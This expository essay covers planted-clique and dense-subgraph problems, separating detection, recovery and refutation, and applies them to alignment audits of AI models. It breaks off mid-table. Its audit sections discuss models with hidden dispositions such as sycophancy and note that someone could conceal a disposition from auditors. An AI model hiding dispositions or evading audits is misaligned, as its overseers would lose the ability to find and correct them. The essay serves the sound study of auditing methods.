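# Detecting and recovering planted structure, and which of the two an audit of an AI model needs

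## Planted problems and the questions asked of them

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a trained AI model has undesired objectives or dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. These conditions make audits hard because a model can be accurate and polite in ordinary use and still behave badly on inputs that rarely come up there, without anyone having intended it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which researchers trained a language model for multi-turn conversation against an open-source reward model, a program that scores replies. The reward model was meant to promote helpfulness, but such a reward can also reinforce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

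An auditor who receives a model like this can ask three questions: whether it has an undesired disposition, what the disposition is and which inputs bring it out, and, if a search finds nothing, whether anyone could prove that there is nothing to find. Mathematicians and computer scientists have posed the same questions about patterns hidden in random data. In these planted problems, a pattern, or planted structure, is put at a random place in otherwise random data. Exact answers are sometimes available for these problems, and progress on one question does not always help with the others. In some cases, a fast algorithm can determine whether a pattern is present, but no known fast algorithm can find it.

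### A dense patch in a random graph

The running example is a graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. In *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, Bresler and Jiang (2023) generate a planted dense subgraph by starting with $n$ vertices and joining each pair independently with probability $q$. They then choose a random set $S$ of $k$ vertices and decide again whether to join each pair within $S$, this time with a higher probability $p$. This makes the vertices in $S$ more tightly connected than the rest of the graph. An observer sees the edges and knows $n$, $k$, $p$ and $q$, but does not see $S$.

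The planted distribution is the distribution of graphs that this procedure generates. The first step alone generates graphs with no patch, and their distribution is the null distribution, which the observer uses as a baseline.

When $p = 1$, every pair of vertices in $S$ is joined by an edge, which makes $S$ a clique. This case is called planted clique, and it is the oldest and most studied problem in the family. Most work on it sets $q = 1/2$, so every other pair is joined with probability 1/2. The figures for cliques below also assume $q = 1/2$.

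### Detection, recovery and refutation

Detection is the task of deciding which of the two distributions produced a given graph. A test $A$ outputs 1 for "planted" and 0 for "null", and its score is the sum of its two error rates:

$$\Pr_{G\sim\text{null}}[A(G)=1]\;+\;\Pr_{G\sim\text{planted}}[A(G)=0].$$

A test that always outputs 1 never misses a clique, but it raises a false alarm on every graph without a planted one, so its two error probabilities sum to exactly 1. A coin toss gets the same score. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls detection strong when this sum tends to 0 as $n$ grows, and weak when it stays below 1 by some fixed amount.

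Recovery starts from a graph that does contain the structure, and the task is to name the members of $S$. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, distinguish several grades of success. In exact recovery, the algorithm returns $S$ itself. In weak recovery, the wrong and missing members together make up a vanishing fraction of $S$. In partial recovery, the returned set shares, on average, at least a constant fraction of its members with $S$. The algorithm has to return a set of the right size, so it cannot succeed by naming every vertex. A random guess of $k$ vertices includes about $k^2/n$ members of $S$, which is a fraction $k/n$ of them. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, that fraction is close to zero, so even partial recovery requires information about where $S$ is.

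Only the planted distribution matters for recovery. Given a graph with no planted structure, a recovery algorithm will still return $k$ vertices, but this does not lower its score. The definition of recovery does not involve the null distribution, so Bresler and Jiang replace that distribution in their proofs with one that is harder to tell from the planted graphs.

Refutation is the task of declaring that a graph does not contain the structure, and never declaring this falsely. In Wein's formulation, a refuter outputs NO or MAYBE. It must output MAYBE on every graph that contains a clique of $k$ vertices, including graphs that an adversary has built to fool it. On graphs from the null distribution, it must output NO with probability tending to 1. For a planted dense subgraph, the refuter must instead output MAYBE on every graph that contains a set of $k$ vertices whose density exceeds a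 stated level. A detector has no guarantee that covers every graph. Its error rate on planted graphs is an average, so it may always miss certain graphs with large cliques.

An algorithm for one of these tasks can sometimes be used to solve another. For example, an algorithm that recovers planted cliques exactly can be turned into a detector. We run it on a graph of unknown origin and answer "planted" if every pair of the $k$ vertices it returns has an edge. This works because a null graph almost never contains a clique that large. A refuter also gives a detector if we read NO as "null" and MAYBE as "planted". Wein points out that these arguments require the null graphs to lack the structure and, for recovery, the answer to be checkable. Neither recovery nor refutation implies the other in general, since recovery is judged on planted graphs and refutation on null graphs. The definitions also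 don't provide a way to get recovery from detection, because a detector outputs a single bit, which doesn't specify where the structure is.

### What is possible and what is efficient

Each of these tasks has two limits. The statistical limit is the weakest signal at which some procedure could succeed with unlimited computing time. The computational limit is the weakest signal at which an efficient procedure could succeed, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the data.

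In planted clique, the signal is the clique's size $k$. Random graphs contain cliques by accident, the largest with close to $2\log_2 n$ vertices. An exhaustive search will find a planted clique somewhat larger than this, but no procedure can detect one somewhat smaller, because it is lost among the accidental ones. Wein notes that the proof of impossibility covers detection, and he expects the same to hold for recovery. For a graph with a million vertices, $2\log_2 n$ is about 40, and there are roughly $10^{192}$ sets of 40 vertices to search. In general the search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ time, which grows faster than any polynomial.

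Efficient algorithms need a much larger clique, of the order of $\sqrt n$, or about 1,000 vertices in a million. Counting each vertex's neighbours shows where the square root comes from. A typical vertex has about $n/2$ neighbours, with a random variation of about $\sqrt n/2$. Belonging to a clique of $k$ vertices adds about $k/2$ more, which is hard to see unless $k$ is at least comparable with $\sqrt n$. Picking out all the members reliably by this method takes a slightly larger clique, because among $n$ vertices a few outsiders will have unusually many neighbours by chance. Kučera showed in 1995 that a clique of the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ is enough.

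Later algorithms removed the logarithm and then reduced the constant in front of $\sqrt n$. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov recovered cliques of $10\sqrt n$ vertices in 1998 from an eigenvector of the matrix that records the edges. Deshpande and Montanari reached about $0.61\sqrt n$ in 2015, in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026), which reviews this history, reaches about $0.33\sqrt n$ in roughly the time it takes to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices. The constant can be reduced further, but in the best known algorithms each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by about $n$. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques that grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

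Planted clique serves as the reference case because all of this holds for both detection and recovery. Mardia (2020), in *Is the space complexity of planted clique recovery the same*, stresses that recovery could have been harder than detection, as it appears to be in related problems such as finding communities in a network. Alon and colleagues proved in 2007 that the two tasks are equivalent for cliques. The tasks do not seem equivalent for dense subgraphs with $p$ below 1, because the total number of edges can reveal that a planted subgraph is present without indicating where it is.

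### The planted clique conjecture

Classical complexity theory does not settle whether efficient algorithms for smaller cliques are impossible or just undiscovered. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But NP-hardness is a worst-case result, about algorithms that must handle every graph. A planted problem is an average-case problem, in which an algorithm has to succeed only on most graphs from a stated distribution. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025), in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference*, give the usual reason for preferring this standard: typical instances in applications do not resemble the worst ones, so worst-case predictions are often too pessimistic.

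A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on average, as finding a planted clique is when the clique is larger than $\sqrt n$. No one knows how to derive the hardness of planted problems from the assumption that P differs from NP. It is also difficult to show that the average-case hardness of one problem implies that of another. Brennan and colleagues remarked in 2019 that nobody could show that hardness of planted clique at edge probability 1/2 implies hardness at 0.49.

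So researchers assume what they cannot prove. In Kunisky and Mao's wording, the planted clique conjecture is that for every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection when

$$k \le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}.$$

It follows that none achieves exact recovery either, because exact recovery would give detection by the check described above. Bresler and Jiang state a stronger form, in which the two error rates of any polynomial-time test sum to at least 1 in the limit, which is no better than a coin toss.

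A proof of the planted clique conjecture would resolve P versus NP, so none is in sight. The conjecture is supported instead by decades of failed attempts to break it and by theorems that rule out particular classes of algorithm. Cryptographers have found this support strong enough to build on. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) construct a public-key encryption scheme whose security rests on planted clique and a second assumption, about noisy linear equations. Their version of the conjecture is stronger in that it also rules out algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time, but they need it to hold for only one exponent below 1/2. The scheme reflects confidence in the conjecture but adds no evidence that it is true.

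### What would correspond to what in an audit

In an audit, the trained model takes the place of the graph, and the disposition takes the place of the hidden set $S$. The data are the model's weights and internal activations if the auditor has white-box access, or its outputs on inputs the auditor chooses if access is black-box. The planted distribution is the range of models that training might produce with the disposition, and the null distribution is the range that comparable training might produce without it. Detection then means deciding whether the model has the disposition, recovery means describing the disposition and the inputs that trigger it, and refutation would mean guaranteeing that the model has no such disposition. This correspondence is an inference, and parts of it are only approximate.

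Of the parts of a planted problem, the null distribution has the loosest counterpart in an audit. In the problems that Wein surveys, the observer knows both distributions in full, including the size of the patch planted in a graph. An auditor has one model, perhaps with a few of its relatives, and cannot draw a thousand clean copies for comparison. Researchers can do part of the planting themselves, and *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. But a success rate on planted models is only half of a detection score, which also needs the false-positive rate on clean models. For instance, the helpfulness experiment in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* used models trained on a reward prone to encourage sycophancy, and the paper's method identified a misaligned objective in 58.8% of trials. That figure does not measure how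 often the method would report a misaligned objective in a clean model.

A planted clique occupies a uniformly random set of vertices, and the observer has no clue to its position beyond the edges. There is no reason to expect training to place dispositions uniformly at random, and any regularity in where they end up would help the auditor. An auditor can also try new inputs and watch what the model does, whereas the observer of a planted clique has only a fixed graph. Wein argues that if an idealised problem is hard, the messier real one is probably even harder. The argument is weaker for audits, because the auditor may have sources of information that the idealised observer lacks. But an audit could also be harder than the idealised problem, since someone who wanted to conceal a disposition might hide it better than random placement would.

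Finally, audits have no obvious counterpart of $k$. There is no agreed unit for how strongly a disposition is present in a model, so thresholds such as $\sqrt n$ do not transfer as they stand. The task definitions are more likely to transfer, since they only require stating what the auditor must output and which models the error rates cover.

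## Detecting structure that cannot be located

Counting a graph's edges can reveal that it contains a planted dense subgraph, even when no known efficient algorithm can find that subgraph. A short calculation gives the weakest subgraph that this count can detect, and how much stronger a subgraph must be for an efficient algorithm to find it.

### The edge-count test

A graph on $n$ vertices has about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the total number of edges in a null graph has a mean of about $qn^2/2$ and a variance of about $q(1-q)n^2/2$. Planting a set of $k$ vertices raises the edge probability by $p-q$ for about $k^2/2$ pairs, which adds about $(p-q)k^2/2$ edges on average. Measured in standard deviations of the total, the excess is

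$$\frac{(p-q)\,k^2/2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\,n^2/2}}\;=\;\frac{k^2(p-q)}{n\sqrt{2q(1-q)}}.$$

The edge-count test answers "planted" when the total exceeds a threshold, which *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (2014) places halfway between the two expected totals. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity strays $t$ or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/t^2$. Both error rates therefore vanish if the excess, in standard deviations, grows without limit. Squaring the expression and dropping the factor of 2 gives the condition that Bresler and Jiang state:

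$$\frac{k^4(p-q)^2}{n^2q(1-q)}\gg 1.$$

The test needs only one pass over the edges. If the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient test does substantially better for groups much larger than $\sqrt n$ in the density ranges researchers have mapped.

### Judging each vertex

A recovery algorithm has to decide about every vertex separately, and the most obvious evidence is the vertex's degree, its number of neighbours. Membership of $S$ raises the expected degree by about $k(p-q)$. The degree of an ordinary vertex has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. The square of the ratio between the two is

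$$\lambda=\frac{k^2(p-q)^2}{nq(1-q)}.$$

The best known efficient algorithms need $\lambda$ of order 1 or more. As with cliques, degrees alone are not quite enough at that level, and better algorithms combine evidence from many vertices. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold in $O(|E| \log^*|V|)$ Time*, analysed one such method, belief propagation. Its first round essentially ranks vertices by degree, and later rounds give more weight to neighbours that already look like members. In sparse graphs, with a group only slightly smaller than a fixed fraction of all vertices, the method finds nearly the whole group when $\lambda$ exceeds $1/e$, about 0.37. Below that value, no algorithm that classifies each vertex using only the part of the graph near it does better than random guessing.

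So a better method lowers the constant, but $\lambda$ still has to be of order 1. The conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed with a much smaller $\lambda$ goes back to *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization* (Chen and Xu, 2014).

The quantity in the edge-count condition equals $\lambda$ multiplied by $k^2/n$. The extra factor arises because the total number of edges is half the sum of all the degrees. Going from one member's degree to the total multiplies the excess by $k/2$, since all $k$ members contribute, but multiplies the noise by only $\sqrt{n/2}$, since random deviations in different parts of the graph largely cancel. The test can therefore detect a combined excess that is far too weak to detect at any single vertex, whereas a recovery algorithm has to detect it vertex by vertex.

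The factor is 1 when $k=\sqrt n$, which explains why planted clique shows no gap. With $p=1$ and $q=1/2$, $\lambda$ is $k^2/n$ and the edge-count quantity is its square, so both reach 1 at the same clique size. A gap appears when the group is much larger than $\sqrt n$ and $p$ is close to $q$.

### A graph with ten billion vertices

When $n=10^{10}$, $k=10^7$, $q=0.5$ and $p=0.502$, the planted set contains about $5\times10^{13}$ pairs. Each pair has an extra 0.002 chance of an edge, so the graph gains about $10^{11}$ edges on average. A null graph has $2.5\times10^{19}$ edges on average, with a standard deviation of about $3.5\times10^9$. The excess is four billionths of the total, but it is 28 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the mean edge counts with and without the planted set is 14 standard deviations from each, so the test is practically never wrong.

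The degree of a single vertex, however, is only weak evidence of membership. Membership raises a vertex's expected degree by $10^7\times0.002=20{,}000$, which is 0.4 of the standard deviation of 50,000, so $\lambda=0.16$. Only one vertex in a thousand is a member. If an algorithm returned the ten million vertices with the highest degrees, about 36,000 of them would be members, compared with 10,000 in a random guess, and more than 99.6% of the list would still be non-members.

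Refining this list does not help much either. The algorithm could count each vertex's neighbours within the list, but 36,000 members raise that count by only about 72, far less than its standard deviation of about 1,600.

The two conditions describe what happens as graphs grow, so no single graph can prove that recovery is hard. But the example belongs to a family of growing graphs, with $k=n^{0.7}$ and $p-q=n^{-0.27}$. Along that family, the edge-count quantity grows like $n^{0.26}$, so detection becomes more reliable, while $\lambda$ shrinks like $n^{-0.14}$, so each degree provides less and less evidence.

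### Enough information, too little time

The graph contains enough information to find $S$. An algorithm with unlimited time could examine every set of ten million vertices and return the one with the most internal edges. *Information Limits for Recovering a Hidden Community* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2015) proved that this search finds all but a vanishing fraction of the members if $k\,d(p\|q)$ grows without limit and stays above $2\ln(n/k)$ by a constant factor. Here $d(p\|q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pair of vertices gives, on average, about whether $p$ or $q$ generated it. For $p$ close to $q$, it is about $(p-q)^2/(2q(1-q))$. In the example, $k\,d(p\|q)$ is about 80 and $2\ln(n/k)$ is 13.8.

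A rough calculation shows why the search works. The number of edges inside $S$ is about 28,000 standard deviations above the average for sets of that size. The number of candidate sets has some 34 million digits, so some will be very dense by chance, but the densest of these should be only about 12,600 standard deviations above the average.

The search is infeasible because of the same 34-million-digit number. Faster methods exist, but they are still far too slow. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) considers the version with Gaussian noise in place of edges, where the best known algorithms take time of order $\exp(n^{2a+o(1)})$ for a signal of strength $n^{-a}$. Applied to this example, and ignoring the slower-growing term in the exponent, this formula still gives a number of steps with about 27,000 digits.

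The problem is hard because efficient algorithms have no approximate estimate of $S$ to start from. If an algorithm already knew $S$, it could judge each vertex by its edges to $S$ alone. Membership would still add 20,000 edges, but the noise would come from ten million pairs instead of ten billion, and its standard deviation would fall from 50,000 to about 1,600. The signal would then be nearly 13 standard deviations. Hajek and colleagues show more generally that whenever exact recovery is possible, a simple voting step can turn an approximate answer into an exact one in linear time, provided the approximate method tolerates slight uncertainty about the group's size.

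Some signals can be detected by counting edges but are too weak for even exhaustive search to locate the members. The condition on $k\,d(p\|q)$ is also necessary, apart from the exact boundary, so no procedure can find nearly all the members when $k\,d(p\|q)$ is well below $2\ln(n/k)$. The table keeps $n$, $k$ and $q$ the same and varies $p$. Its conclusions are approximate because they apply limit theorems to a finite graph.

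| $p$ | Excess in total edges (standard deviations) | Rise in a member's degree (standard deviations) | $k\,d(p\Vert q)$, to compare with 13.8 | Finding most of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5004 | 5.7 | 0.08 | 3.2 | impossible for any procedure |
| 0.502 | 28 | 0.4 | 80 | possible by exhaustive search; no efficient algorithm known |
| 0.52 | 283 | 4 | 8,000 | possible efficiently |

The edge count detects the group in all three rows. In the first row it even outperforms a detector that searches for the densest set of $k$ vertices, because dense sets that arise by chance hide the planted one. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) shows that in a Gaussian version of the problem, once $k$ exceeds about $n^{2/3}$, averaging over all pairs detects signals as weak as any procedure can. In the example, $n^{2/3}$ is about 4.6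 million, so a group of ten million falls in that range.

### Planted dense cycles

The gap does not depend on the planted graph having more edges in total. Mao, Wein and Zhang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery Gap for Planted Dense Cycles*, place $n$ vertices at random on a circle of circumference 1. Two vertices at most $\tau/2$ apart share an edge with probability $p$, and all other pairs do so with a lower probability $q$. Each vertex is then close to about $n\tau$ others, and the close pairs form a dense band around the circle. Similar structures occur in social networks, where people have stronger ties to those near them, and in genome assembly, which puts fragments in order.

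The null graph in this problem has edge probability $\tau p+(1-\tau)q$, chosen so that both kinds of graph have the same expected number of edges, so counting edges no longer works. If the null graph had density $q$ instead, a count would again detect the cycle. Mao and colleagues count signed triangles. For each triple of vertices, the test computes how far each of the three possible edges is above or below its average and multiplies the three deviations. It then adds up the products. The sum tends to be larger with a planted cycle because two vertices that are near a third are often near each other.

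A rough calculation gives the threshold when $p$ and $q$ are fixed. On the order of $n^3\tau^2$ triples consist of vertices that are all close together, and each adds a fixed amount to the sum on average. The random fluctuation of the sum is of order $n^{3/2}$, so the excess becomes detectable when $\tau$ is much larger than $n^{-3/4}$.

Recovery here means deciding whether two given vertices are close. One clue is the number of neighbours they share. Closeness raises this number by order $n\tau$, and its random variation is of order $\sqrt n$, so the clue is useful only when $\tau$ is much larger than $n^{-1/2}$. The recovery algorithm that Mao and colleagues analyse extends this idea by counting longer walks between the two vertices that never visit a vertex twice.

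The thresholds they prove agree with this arithmetic. For

$$n^{-3/4}\ll\tau\ll n^{-1/2},$$

with $p$ a fixed multiple of $q$, the triangle test detects the cycle, while low-degree polynomials in the edge data, a class that covers many of the best efficient algorithms, fail to recover it. With a hundred million vertices, the range runs from about 100 close neighbours per vertex to about 10,000. In sparser graphs $np$ takes the place of $n$ in both limits, so the gap persists as long as typical degrees grow as a power of $n$.

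The triangle test and the edge count both work because they add up a very large number of weak contributions. Far fewer of these contributions help answer a question about one vertex or one pair.

### Which shapes are hard to recover

*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, July 2026) considers any planted graph $\Gamma$, including dense groups and dense cycles, with edge probabilities $p$ and $q$ that stay fixed as $n$ grows. The number of edges per vertex in $\Gamma$ matters most, though detection and recovery depend on it in different ways.

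Exact recovery depends on the sparsest part of the pattern. Huleihel splits $\Gamma$ into layers, removing the densest part first, then the part with the most remaining edges per new vertex, and so on. Even with unlimited computing time, exact recovery requires the last layer to have at least on the order of $\log n$ edges per vertex. A clique with one extra vertex attached by a single edge does not meet this condition, however large the clique is. An algorithm may find the clique, but it cannot distinguish the edge to the extra vertex from the many single edges in the background.

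A single conspicuous feature can make a planted pattern detectable even when exact recovery is impossible because other parts cannot be identified. Suppose a graph with $10^{10}$ vertices and $q=0.5$ contains a planted star, one centre joined to a million leaves, with $p=1$. The star adds about 500,000 edges at its centre, which raises the centre's degree by ten standard deviations. Chance alone produces a highest degree between six and seven standard deviations above the mean, so the star is easy to detect and its centre is easy to find. But the centre has about five billion neighbours, and no procedure can tell which million are the leaves.

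Computing time adds a second requirement. Huleihel shows that low-degree polynomials fail at even approximate recovery when $\Gamma$ has fewer than $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ edges per vertex for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. They succeed above $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ if all the vertices of $\Gamma$ have similar degrees. Patterns whose edges per vertex lie well above $\log n$ and well below $\sqrt n$ throughout therefore have a computational gap, meaning that exhaustive search can recover them but no known efficient algorithm can. Cliques can fall in this range, and so can complete bipartite graphs, in which every vertex of one group is joined to every vertex of another. Whether a complete bipartite graph does so depends on the size of its smaller group.

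Patterns with very uneven degrees are less well understood. In one of Huleihel's examples, half the vertices form a clique and each of the others has only a few edges, all leading into the clique. Ranking vertices by degree misses these other vertices, but an algorithm can find them by counting longer paths, because their few edges lead to well-connected vertices. Huleihel also analyses a convex relaxation of exhaustive search, which is efficient and applies to any pattern. The relaxation matches the $\sqrt n$ limit for cliques and balanced bipartite graphs but falls short of the statistical limit for some other shapes. Huleihel conjectures that no efficient algorithm can close that gap.

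The pattern's shape also determines whether efficient algorithms can detect less than unlimited computing could. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) finds such a gap exactly when the pattern's density grows as a positive power of its size. Choi and colleagues' Gaussian results fit this, with no gap for stars, thin paths, thin cycles or spanning trees, and a gap for cliques, collections of cliques and thick cycles.

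These results imply that there can be a detection-recovery gap even when the planted parts are complete cliques. Suppose a graph with $10^{10}$ vertices and $q=0.5$ contains ten thousand separate cliques of ten thousand vertices each. Together they add about $2.5\times10^{11}$ edges, which is 71 standard deviations of the total edge count, so counting edges detects them. Each clique is also far larger than any that chance would produce. But a member's degree rises by only 5,000, a tenth of a standard deviation, and the pattern has about 5,000 edges per vertex, well below $\sqrt n$, which is 100,000. If the cliques grow like $n^{0.4}$ in both size and number, the pattern satisfies Huleihel's condition for low-degree polynomials to fail at recovery. Adding more cliques would make detection easier, because their extra edges add up, but each clique would remain as hard to locate.

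### What a positive result says

A positive edge-count test means that the graph has more edges than the null distribution would plausibly produce, but it gives no information about where the extra edges are. Renumbering the vertices moves the planted set without changing the total number of edges, so for an observer who sees only the total, every set of $k$ vertices is exactly as likely to be $S$ as it was before the test.

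The total also gives little information about the kind of structure present. In the first example, the extra $10^{11}$ edges came from a slightly raised density among ten million vertices. A single clique of about 632,000 vertices would add the same number, as would a rise in $q$ from 0.5 to 0.500000002 across the whole graph with no planted structure. The excess is evidence of a planted set only because the problem specifies the baseline exactly.

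More elaborate detectors partly share this limitation. Huleihel cites a 2024 result by Yu and colleagues that, at fixed edge probabilities, the best tests built from constant-degree polynomials always count stars. The number of stars in a graph depends only on its vertices' degrees, so such a test cannot distinguish two patterns that give the vertices the same degrees. An excess of signed triangles is more informative because it shows that edges cluster, but both a dense group and a dense cycle produce one.

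An auditor might face the same situation, although this is an inference from the mathematics, and these papers do not examine it. A score that adds up slight deviations over many thousands of a model's answers could distinguish the model from related clean models without showing which inputs produce the difference or whether it is harmful.

After a positive test, an observer can learn something from running efficient recovery algorithms even if they fail. Known algorithms would find a clique of 632,000 vertices, which is more than six times $\sqrt n$. If they return nothing, the observer can rule out such a clique, and the excess must come from something more diffuse, such as a large group with slightly raised density, many small cliques, or an error in the assumed value of $q$.

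## The evidence that locating it is hard

No one has proved that efficient recovery is impossible when $\lambda$ is much smaller than 1. Such a proof would separate P from NP, as would a proof of the planted clique conjecture. Researchers have instead proved that one broad class of algorithms fails, and that an efficient recovery algorithm would contradict other hardness conjectures. These results rest on different assumptions, and some cover only part of the range where researchers believe recovery is hard.

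### A matrix in place of a graph

Much of this work replaces the graph with a matrix of numbers. In the planted submatrix problem, an observer sees a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix

$$Y=\mu\,vv^\top+W,$$

where $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 off the diagonal. Each entry of the vector $v$ is 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, so about $k=\rho n$ rows belong to a hidden group. An entry of $Y$ has mean $\mu$ if its row and column both belong to the group, and mean 0 if not. The number $\mu$ corresponds to $(p-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in a graph, and $\lambda$ becomes $\mu^2\rho^2n$.

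The usual scaling sets $\mu=n^{-a}$ and $\rho=n^{-b}$, with $b$ below 1/2. A larger $a$ means a weaker signal and a larger $b$ means a smaller group. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, review the known limits, which become simple inequalities:

- Adding up all the entries detects the group if $a+2b<1$.
- Exhaustive search finds the group if $2a+b<1$.
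- Known efficient algorithms find the group only if $2a+2b<1$.

At $a=b=0.3$, the three sums are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, so the group is easy to detect and possible to find, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Measured in standard deviations, the excess in the total of all entries grows like $n^{0.1}$, while the excess in a single member's row total shrinks like $n^{-0.1}$.

### What low-degree polynomials can estimate

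Schramm and Wein ask how accurately a polynomial in the entries of $Y$ can estimate $x=v_1$, which is 1 if the first row belongs to the group. They define the degree-$D$ minimum mean squared error as

$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}=\inf_{\deg f\le D}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(Y)-x)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over planted matrices only. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers $\rho$ has an error of $\rho-\rho^2$, so a polynomial is useful only if it does better than that.

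Schramm and Wein proved that when $a+b>1/2$, polynomials of degree up to $n^\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon>0$ that depends on $a$ and $b$, have an error of at least $\rho-(1+o(1))\rho^2$. This is almost no better than the constant answer. When $a+b<1/2$, some polynomial of constant degree reduces the error to a vanishing fraction of $\rho$. This change occurs exactly where the known efficient algorithms stop working. They also proved a matching result for planted dense subgraphs.

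Low-degree polynomials are useful to study because they include good approximations to many of the best algorithms. Power iteration, for example, finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix. Each multiplication raises the degree by one, and about $\log n$ rounds are enough when the leading eigenvalue exceeds the others by a constant factor. Researchers therefore treat the failure of polynomials of degree somewhat above $\log n$ as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm works. Other restricted classes of algorithms have been less reliable guides. Schramm and Wein point out that the natural Markov chain methods do worse on planted clique than the best known algorithms. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through noisy averages, suggest a detection-recovery gap in tensor principal component analysis,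 but efficient algorithms show that there is none.

The lower bound on the error is difficult to prove because the entries of a planted matrix depend on one another. Minimising the error is equivalent to maximising the correlation

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}=\sup_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(Y)\,x]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(Y)^2]}},\qquad \mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}=\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}^2 .$$

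The maximum has an exact formula, but using it requires inverting a very large matrix of averages, and no one has found a tractable inverse. Hopkins and Steurer had earlier avoided this problem by averaging the denominator over null matrices, whose entries are independent. Schramm and Wein show that the quantity then tracks the detection threshold instead. When detection is easy, a polynomial can score arbitrarily high by taking much larger values on planted matrices than on null ones, even if it gives almost no information about which rows are members.

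Their own method keeps the planted average and simplifies it. They write $Y$ as a signal $X$ plus noise $Z$ and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square is at least the square of the average, to the signal alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(X+Z)^2\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big(\mathbb{E}_X f(X+Z)\big)^2 .$$

The matrix that they have to invert is now triangular, so they can write down its inverse. The inequality loses little where recovery is hard, because the value of a low-degree polynomial there depends almost entirely on the noise. The result is

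$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}^2\le\sum_{|\alpha|\le D}\frac{\kappa_\alpha^2}{\alpha!},$$

where $\alpha$ lists which matrix entries appear in a product and how often, and $\kappa_\alpha$ is the joint cumulant of $x$ and the signal parts of those entries. A joint cumulant is zero whenever the quantities split into two independent sets, so only patterns of entries that connect to the first row contribute.

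A rough count of tree-shaped patterns shows where the threshold comes from. A tree with $e$ edges that includes row 1 also includes $e$ other rows, so for fixed $e$ there are on the order of $n^e$ such trees. Each contributes about $(\mu^e\rho^{e+1})^2$, and together they contribute about $\rho^2(\mu^2\rho^2n)^e=\rho^2\lambda^e$. If $\lambda$ is small, the sum over all tree sizes stays close to $\rho^2$, the squared correlation that the constant estimator achieves. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the contributions grow with tree size and the bound becomes useless.

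The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it is weak at practical sizes. It applies only when $D(D+1)\sqrt\lambda$ is below 1. For a matrix with ten billion rows and $a=b=0.3$, $\sqrt\lambda$ is 0.1, so the theorem covers only degrees 1 and 2. The highest degree it covers grows like $n^{0.05}$, which overtakes the natural logarithm of $n$ only when $n$ passes about $10^{39}$. The theorem is strong evidence about how the difficulty grows, but it provides little evidence about any particular matrix.

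### A quieter baseline

A reduction can provide evidence about all efficient algorithms at once. It converts instances of a problem presumed to be hard into instances of another problem, so that an efficient algorithm for the second would also solve the first. If the planted clique conjecture is true, the obvious reduction here cannot exist. It would convert graphs with a planted clique into graphs with a planted dense subgraph, and graphs without a clique into null graphs. Counting edges separates these two kinds of graph, so the reduction would yield an efficient detector for small cliques.

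Bresler and Jiang avoid this problem by replacing the null distribution, which plays no part in the definition of recovery. The replacement can be any distribution whose graphs contain no dense group of $k$ vertices. A recovery algorithm then gives a detector much as it does for cliques, except that the detector outputs "planted" if the returned set has a density above $(p+q)/2$. So if no efficient test can distinguish the planted graphs from some null distribution of this kind, no efficient algorithm can recover the group.

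The null distribution they choose is a random graph with edge probability

$$p_0=q+(p-q)\frac{k^2}{n^2},$$

which gives it the same expected number of edges as the planted graph. For the graph with ten billion vertices in the previous section, $p_0$ is 0.500000002. Counting edges no longer works against this mean-corrected null, but members still have slightly higher degrees than other vertices, so the degrees vary slightly more than they should. Their variance rises by a fraction of about $\lambda k/n$, while chance alone changes it by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The variance therefore detects the group when $\lambda k/\sqrt n$ is large. In the ten-billion-vertex example, the excess is about 11 standard deviations.

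Bresler and Jiang prove that, if a variant of the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient test does substantially better than the degree variance test against the mean-corrected null. Recovery must then be hard wherever the degree variance test fails. The table shows which cases this covers when $q$ is fixed and $p-q$ shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$.

| Size of the group | Does the edge count detect it? | Can an algorithm find it? | Does the reduction show that finding it is hard? |
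|---|---|---|---|
| below $n^{0.6}$ | no | no, even with unlimited time | not needed |
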